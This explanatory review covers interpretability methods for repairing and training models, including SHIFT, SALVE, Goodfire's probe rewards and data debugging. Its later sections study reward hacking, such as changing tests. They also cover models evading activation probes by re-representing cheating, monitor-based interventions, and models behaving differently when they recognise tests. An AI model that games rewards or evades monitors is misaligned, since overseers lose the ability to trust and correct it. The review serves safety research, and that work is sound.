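| Method | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
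|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen by software | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen by software | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An answer that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. The researchers chose features at least as well as the software did, even though the software used balanced labels and the researchers chose to rely on their knowledge of the task instead.

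The researchers also tried to judge neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate test, machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the classifier's most influential SAE features at 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for its neurons. But these "neurons" included the outputs of whole parts of a layer. Arora and colleagues blame this choice for neurons' poor results in earlier work. Someone repeating SHIFT with the activations of individual neurons might find them easier to judge.

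When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing features raised accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining then raised it to 95.0%, the same accuracy as training on balanced data. So the researchers had identified the features responsible for the bias, but removing them damaged the classifier until it was retrained. Removing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either model.

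### Would deleting a few words have worked?

SHIFT's strong result may have little to do with looking inside the model. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that, on this dataset of biographies, 10 of the 55 rejected features produce most of the improvement. These 10 come from before the model's first layer, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Removing just those 10 gives an accuracy of 85.6%, while removing the other 45 gives 84%, but only 58.5% for the worst group.

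The post then tries a repair that requires no interpretability. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on what remains. This reaches 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The comparison slightly favors word deletion, because the new classifier reads an earlier layer of the model. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gives 86.5%.

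Both repairs rely on knowing that gender shouldn't count in this task. SHIFT also uses knowledge of the network, but editing the text works nearly as well here. The post's author concludes only that the task is too easy to show what SHIFT can do, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

Unlike deleting words, inspecting features can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. The experiment couldn't test this advantage because the researchers had planted the gender cue themselves. FIND's religion task comes closer to testing it, since the workers could reject features for the names Keith and Gregg without anyone listing them in advance. A convincing test would plant a cue that the inspectors don't know about and that no short list of words can capture, such as a reward model's preference for flattery over correctness.

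### A language model as the judge

If the person contributes only task knowledge, a language model might be able to replace them. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read five exemplars and five promoted tokens for each feature, then rate how closely the feature related to gender and to profession.

They compared its ratings with human labels, using Cohen's kappa:

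κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement is 50%, those values correspond to 72% and 79% agreement. That is fairly low for a question as simple as whether a feature concerns gender, and the researchers had already adjusted the prompts after checking 60 examples they had labeled themselves. Claude's most common mistake was missing a connection. Newer models would probably do better.

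To score a repair, Karvonen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after repair − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training data − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia scores (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, without retraining. Removing the neurons chosen by software scores 44%.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use such scores to compare SAEs, and found that the scores with and without Claude's judgments were closely correlated (r = 0.81). This suggests that the judge matters little for ranking SAEs. Repairs could still work less well without the judge, because two sets of scores can be closely correlated even if one is always lower.

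They also tested a version that needs no judge, which trains a probe to detect gender and removes the features that contribute most to the probe. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) automates the choice in a similar way and tries removing between 1 and 200 of the features most involved in predicting gender. Both methods need examples with gender labels, so a person must already have decided that gender is the problem, but nobody has to judge each feature.

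Other work reduces the compute needed to find features for a person to judge. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit a simple equation that predicts the label from as few features as possible. Their method needs only recorded activations, whereas the usual attribution methods also need gradients. They repeated the SHIFT task on three language models, picked out the gender features by hand, and got comparable accuracy with much less compute. The user should still ablate those features to confirm that they influence the classifier.

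### Turning a feature into a lasting edit

SHIFT sets features to zero while the model runs, so the SAE has to stay attached. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, writes the change into the weights of an image classifier instead. He trains an SAE on the list of numbers just before the final layer, finds the features that are most active for each class, and uses heatmaps and synthetic images to check what they respond to. He then edits the final layer's weights:

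w′ = w × max(0, 1 ± α|c|)

Each weight w connects one number in the list to one class, c is that number's entry in the chosen feature's direction, and α is the strength of the edit. A plus sign strengthens the feature and a minus sign weakens it.

In this invented example, a user weakens a "church" feature with α = 1:

| | Activation | c | Old weight | New weight | Old contribution | New contribution |
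|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Second number | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Score for "church" | | | | | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The first number loses most of its influence because the feature relies on it heavily. The edit needs no extra software when the model runs, but it also changes how those numbers contribute to every other class.

Flovik tested the method on a classifier with ten classes. The classifier classified one photograph, which contained both a church and a golf ball, as a church. After he suppressed the church feature, it classified the photograph as a golf ball. On the test set, the same edit reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. ROME and ordinary steering did about as well.

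In SALVE, Flovik edits a classifier so that it no longer recognizes churches. This shows control over the model, but it isn't a repair, because nothing was wrong with how the classifier recognized churches. Flovik chose the edits himself and ran no user study, so the paper provides no evidence on whether people who inspect a model repair it better.

One of his examples does show why a repair might need both kinds of knowledge. He found a feature that responds to towers and is active for churches and for some petrol pumps. Suppressing this feature, which someone might reject as a spurious cue for petrol pumps, lowered accuracy on them, apparently because some old pumps are shaped like columns. Accuracy on churches hardly changed, presumably because the classifier can also recognise them by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly. A person can decide whether a tower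 is a fair sign of a petrol pump, but could have predicted the effect on chain saws only by experimenting on the network.

### A doctor's correction in words

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published at Oxford in January 2026, proposes to divide the work along these lines. In one of its examples, a doctor asks why a model recommends against surgery and learns that the patient's hair colour was a factor. The doctor replies that hair colour shouldn't matter. An AI agent then supplies the network knowledge:

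1. It turns the correction into hypotheses about what the model is doing, and tests them.
2. It finds the responsible features, neurons or layers.
3. It tries several edits, which may include steering, weight editing and fine-tuning, and measures how well each one fixes the fault and what else it changes.
4. It shows the doctor the best option with its predicted side effects.
5. If the doctor approves, it changes the weights permanently and checks the result.

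This is a sensible division, since few doctors will learn to read an attribution graph. The agent would also check whether the fault returns in another form, such as when a model that no longer relies on "age" starts to rely on "date of birth". But the agenda is a proposal and has no results yet.

One of the checks the agenda proposes is weak. The agent can adjust the model's weights until a decoder trained like LatentQA's outputs "No" to "Is hair color influencing this decision?", then check the repair with the same decoder. But the model may only have learned to produce activations that the decoder decodes incorrectly. A better test is to change the hair colour in otherwise identical patient records and see whether the recommendation changes. The agenda's plan to test the edited model on varied patients could include this.

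The person's knowledge of the task can also be wrong. In another example from the agenda, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, but the agenda treats jet lag as more probable and proposes steering the model toward that diagnosis. However, breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which neither diagnosis covers. This mistake would affect one patient if a doctor made it in conversation, but every similar patient afterwards if it became a permanent edit. The agent's tests might not catch it, because they measure whether the edit does what the doctor asked.

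### Inspection or corrected data?

Barez expects edits to specific components to require fewer resources than fine-tuning and to be harder to undo. The agenda lists ROME and doctors who see only the model's outputs as comparisons, but not fine-tuning on corrected examples. Fine-tuning is the most important alternative because the agent could turn the doctor's sentence into training data just as easily as into an edit. It could write hundreds of pairs of patient records that differ only in hair colour, give both records in each pair the same recommendation, and fine-tune the model on them.

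FIND and SALVE don't make such a comparison either. FIND mentions that adding gender-swapped copies of the training texts can reduce bias, but it doesn't compare this method with its word clouds.

Only the SHIFT experiments come close to a fair comparison, and the result is roughly a tie. SHIFT with retraining reached 93.1% accuracy without any corrected data. Training on balanced data reached 93.0% and did somewhat better on the worst group. Both results come from training only a simple classifier on top of the language model, so the tie may not hold when the whole model is fine-tuned. The comparison also used the full balanced dataset, so it is unclear how few corrected biographies would have been enough. A person could probably find and label a good number of biographies of male nurses and female professors in the time it takes to judge 67 features.

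A fair study would give three groups of doctors the same faulty model and the same amount of time. One group would see an explanation of the model's internals before asking for a correction, and another would see only its answers. The third would see an explanation taken from a different patient's case, because any explanation might make people look more carefully. The same agent would carry out every correction, once as an edit and once by fine-tuning. If the first group's repairs worked better on new patients than the third group's, the doctors would have benefited from seeing inside the model.

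## Should understanding also guide training?

The repairs described so far all start with a finished model. Goodfire argues that developers should use interpretability earlier, during training, so that fewer faults need repair.

### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as expensive guesswork. Developers train a model, test it, change the data or the reward in the hope of improving it, and train again. They find out what the model learned from the data only afterwards, and only if they thought to test for it. The essay proposes "intentional design", in which developers would inspect what the model is about to learn from each example and decide which parts to keep.

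The essay illustrates this with a text that solves simple maths problems in pirate speech. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, the software calculates this for each SAE feature at each token, then averages over the text:

effect = feature's activation × (gradient · feature's direction)

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). A maths feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2 has an effect of 3 × 2 = 6, and a pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and an activation of 4 has an effect of 1 × 4 = 4. A developer could then ask to keep the maths change and drop the pirate change.

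According to the essay, the obvious fix of deleting the pirate direction from every update eventually fails, because the training data still contain pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. The essay says better algorithms exist but doesn't show one working on this example. It also concedes that a developer could solve the problem by training on pairs of pirate and ordinary solutions.

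The proposal is more attractive when a model learns something nobody expected. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that something was "off", and better debugging tools might have let them find the cause.

### Rewarding a model through its activations

Goodfire's first large demonstration concerns hallucination. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims, using probes to supply the reward:

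1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual replies. One probe finds the individual claims, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the software asks Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Further probes score the withdrawal or correction. The software multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance to get the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma on this reward.

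Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web, labeled the probes' training data. Using Gemini as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The company reports 58% fewer hallucinations than in the original Gemma. That figure applies to the whole system, which also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to pick one:

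| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the reply make later claims more accurate | 35% |
| The corrections themselves resolve false claims | 13% |

Someone who downloaded the trained model without the probes would therefore get only the 10% reduction. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring, and with its corrections placed in the reply, had a total reduction of about 31%. Training and the choice among 32 candidates together account for the remaining 27 or so points.

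The side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than a point. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per reply, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Repeated corrections occasionally made the rest of a reply degenerate.

Gemini also graded the final results, using much the same procedure that produced the training labels. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the same mistake would affect both the reward and the reported improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces this risk.

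The experiment is good evidence that internal signals can provide a reward that takes little compute. It is weaker evidence for basing training on understanding, because the probes learned to imitate a grader, and nobody had to find out why Gemma invents facts.

A forum post from outside the company, *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, uses SAE features instead. It adds a reward at every token to the usual reward for a correct answer, and reports that a small Qwen model's score on school maths problems rose from 64% to 83%. This 19-point gain is relative to the model before this training, so it includes any gain the usual reward would have produced alone. A version that used the same features to score whole answers reached 76%, which suggests that rewarding individual tokens helped.

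### From a fault to the examples that taught it

Goodfire's other main project looks for faults in the data before training. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. A standard method called DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. In June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues published *Anatomy of Post-Training*, which studies Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 response pairs from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 described the project in September.

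Their software runs both responses through an SAE, groups features that tend to be active together, and groups similar examples. For each combination it calculates:

Δ = average disparity inside the group of examples − average disparity outside it

The disparity is positive if the features are more active in the preferred response and negative if they are more active in the rejected one. Suppose refusal features have an average disparity of −0.50 for dangerous requests presented as fiction and −0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.45, and the model will probably learn from the data to comply with dangerous requests when they are presented as fiction.

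A public viewer lets users click on a group and read the examples behind the prediction, which a summary of the dataset would not show. It also recalculates Δ on two halves of the data, and Goodfire marks a result with a tick if Δ has the same sign in both. A coincidental result would pass that test half the time, so users should also look at the size of the effect.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its features changed in new replies. Predictions for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on other prompts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that this method is better than having a language model read the data,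 because a language model has to guess what another model will learn. The 90% figure doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the method's predictions with such guesses.

The method did find real faults. Training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response accepted a fictional pretext and the rejected one refused. They also found that the trained model flattered people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics and invented links when asked for help on sensitive topics. One group of examples taught it to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The best argument for looking at the data this way is that it can reveal faults like this one, which nobody would have written a test for.

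### Which fixes worked?

Once they had identified an unwanted lesson, Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to keep the model from learning it:

| Fix | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Filtering | The software removes examples or tokens that express the concept |
| Reward shaping | It subtracts a score for the concept from the reward |
| Inoculation prompting | It adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and later removes the instruction |
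| Steering | It adds the concept to the activations, so the weights have less need to learn it |

Reward shaping replaces the reward r with:

r′ = r − λs

Here s is the concept's score and λ is the strength of the correction. If a flattering reply has a reward of 6 and a flattery score of 3, and a plain reply has a reward of 5 and a score of 0, training favours the flattering one. With λ = 0.5, the flattering reply's reward falls to 4.5 while the plain reply's stays at 5, so training favours the plain one.

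The researchers first planted a fault by rewriting 5% of the examples to mention goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its replies, and all four fixes greatly reduced this. The experiment tests the fixes much better than it tests discovery, because the researchers built the goblin direction from examples they had written for that purpose. Goodfire nevertheless presents the result as proof that it can find and fix a known fault.

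Natural faults were harder to fix. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without making models refuse harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it. They also tried to correct four narrower behaviours, including the flattery about physics and the invented links. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

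The fixes also changed things the researchers hadn't targeted. Most methods that reduced one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as emoji and tables. SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less. In another experiment, the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, and its general accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the change.

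Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports a larger success on OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model that also became more compliant with harmful requests during preference training. Removing the examples that a probe flagged cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead cut it by 78%. Goodfire says that the probe did better than a language-model judge and a gradient-based method and, once trained, cost a tenth as much.

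Refusal may be an unusually favourable case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from example answers. The experimenters scored 25,000 examples for their likely contribution to each of several behaviours, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. They then compared it with a model retrained after removing examples at random. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model learned only from narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples. The experimenters suspect that almost any such training makes the model act like an assistant, which brings those behaviours with it. Refusal was the main exception. If they are right, tracing a behaviour to particular examples will often fail because no small set of examples is responsible.

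### Can training spoil the monitor?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research as outside organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. Goodfire's independence also deserves attention because OpenAI considered buying the company, which Anthropic backs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The agreements cover assessment, so they don't show that OpenAI trains its models with Goodfire's methods.

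An assessor who monitors a model's activations needs them to mean what they meant when the monitor was built. The main objection to intentional design is that training on an internal signal can destroy that meaning. Suppose a model's activations are (4, 0) when it cheats, and a probe reads only the first number, so its score is 4. If training penalises that score, the model can either stop cheating or represent cheating as (0, 4). In the second case, later layers can learn to use the second number, so the model still cheats even though the probe's score is 0.

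Online critics call this the "Most Forbidden Technique". The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire, but allows that choosing among the parts of an update might differ from penalising bad thoughts. A commenter on the post replies that it would differ only if developers could interpret every part correctly. Otherwise, the unwanted lesson would move into the parts they don't understand.

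Goodfire accepts in its essay that simple versions of training against a probe fail this way. Its main remedy is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the text written by the model in training, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Changing how the trained model represents a false claim can't raise the reward, because the probe doesn't read the trained model's activations. The model can still learn to write text that gets an undeserved score, as it could with any automatic grader.

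Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked after training. They used the reward probes to choose among 32 corrections, and the success rate was almost the same whether the probes read activations from the original model or the trained one. The separate monitoring probe, which was not used in the reward, caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. These results are encouraging, but the first comparison comes from a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that evasion might appear with more training.

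In one of their own experiments, Bhalla and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they steered with a refusal direction during training to strengthen refusals. Afterwards, that direction had less effect on the model. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker, though by less. They suggest that the model learned to bypass the intervention because the preference data trained it towards the opposite behaviour. Steering on the rejected responses, to account for the unwanted lesson instead of opposing it, preserved the direction better. This gives some support to the essay's advice not to work against the data, but the failure also shows that a plausible method can damage the tool it relies on.

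### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by changing the tests a program must pass. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark, compares two ways to use a monitor that detects reward hacking. A penalty lowers the reward of any attempt the monitor flags, while screening leaves flagged attempts out of the training update. When the monitor had access to the truth about which attempts were hacks, these interventions stopped the hacking, and the models performed at least as well as one trained where no hack was possible.

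A perfect monitor cannot be evaded, so this result shows what the interventions could achieve, but not whether a real probe would stay accurate under them. With either screening or a penalty, an attempt that cheats without setting off the monitor keeps its full reward, so training can still favour cheating that the monitor misses.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) uses probes, language-model judges and artificial monitors, which can help separate ordinary mistakes from evasion. The researchers made the artificial monitors 90%, 70% or 50% accurate by flipping some of the true labels at random, and a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. If a real probe that starts out 90% accurate leads to much more hacking than the artificial 90% monitor, the model has probably learned which hacks the probe misses.

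A deception probe can also stop detecting cheating without the model evading it. If training keeps rewarding cheating, the model may stop representing it as deceptive, and the probe would then have nothing to detect. A better deception probe would miss the cheating too, so the remedy in that case is to stop rewarding it.

There may be no reason to take the risk when the hack is visible in the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* finds that the hacks that emerge in tasks with verifiable rewards are often simple and obvious. A probe would be most useful for subtle hacks, but these hardly ever occurred during training, so the model was never rewarded for them.

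### Keeping an independent check

Developers can use a monitor during training without making it part of the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes pausing a run when probes detect hacking, then repairing the task that made it possible. The company found hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks, although its examples include copying a remembered solution as well as gaming the tests. Repairing a task removes the reward for cheating, even in attempts the probe would have missed. A team that keeps changing tasks until the probe stops detecting hacking is still selecting for models that don't trigger it, but the team makes a few dozen choices, while reinforcement learning would make many thousands of updates.

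Changing the preference data also keeps the probe's score out of the reward, but any examples the probe fails to flag stay in the data.

The essay's other answer is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Faster tools such as SAEs would guide training, and slower ones, such as decoders that answer questions about activations, would test the result. The essay acknowledges that this is untested and that different tools may share assumptions about how models represent things. Reading a model's written reasoning is another check, and it doesn't require access to activations. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model reading an agent's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

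These invented figures show what the checks can and can't reveal about a model that cheats in 20% of its attempts before training:

| After training | Flagged by the reward probe | Flagged by a held-out monitor | Actual cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cheats less | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| It evades the reward probe only | 2% | 18% | 19% |
| It evades both | 2% | 3% | 19% |

The held-out monitor exposes the second case but not the third. To detect the third, developers need behavioural tests where they already know what counts as cheating, such as tasks with a planted loophole.

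### Are human concepts too coarse?

Even a monitor that nobody evades may measure the wrong thing. Reward shaping assumes that a developer can subtract one concept without changing the others. In the formatting experiments, "bold text" was often too closely tied to style in general to isolate. Flattery about physics combines a topic with a way of speaking, and a developer who suppresses it still wants the model to be polite and to agree with people who are right. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods need to represent how concepts depend on one another.

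A related objection is that general methods with more computation have usually beaten systems built around human ideas, a pattern in the history of AI known as the "bitter lesson". Goodfire replies in its essay that intentional design applies more computation to the training process, including AI systems that inspect each update, rather than writing human rules into the model. That is a fair description of the aim, but it doesn't show that using the extra computation for inspection works better than using it for more varied data or better graders. To find out, someone would have to give each approach the same amount of computation and compare the results on faults that neither team knew about.

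### When each argument holds

Goodfire's argument is strongest when a reliable check exists but is too expensive to run on every example. Hallucination is a good example, because a grader with web search can label a sample of claims, probes can extend those labels to other claims with little compute, and the grader can later test whether the probes still work. The behaviour must also show up clearly in the data, as refusal did. If a developer can run the check on every example, the general methods have the advantage, and the developer can reward correct behaviour directly.

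The critics' case is strongest when the internal signal is the only evidence. A web search can't establish, for example, whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. If developers penalise the model whenever a probe detects that recognition, and the detections stop, they can't tell whether the model has stopped recognising tests or the probe has stopped working. The risk grows if the probe reads the model being trained, if training runs for a long time, or if the data keep rewarding what the penalty discourages. In such cases it is safer to leave the probe out of training, and to change the tasks or the data when it flags a problem.
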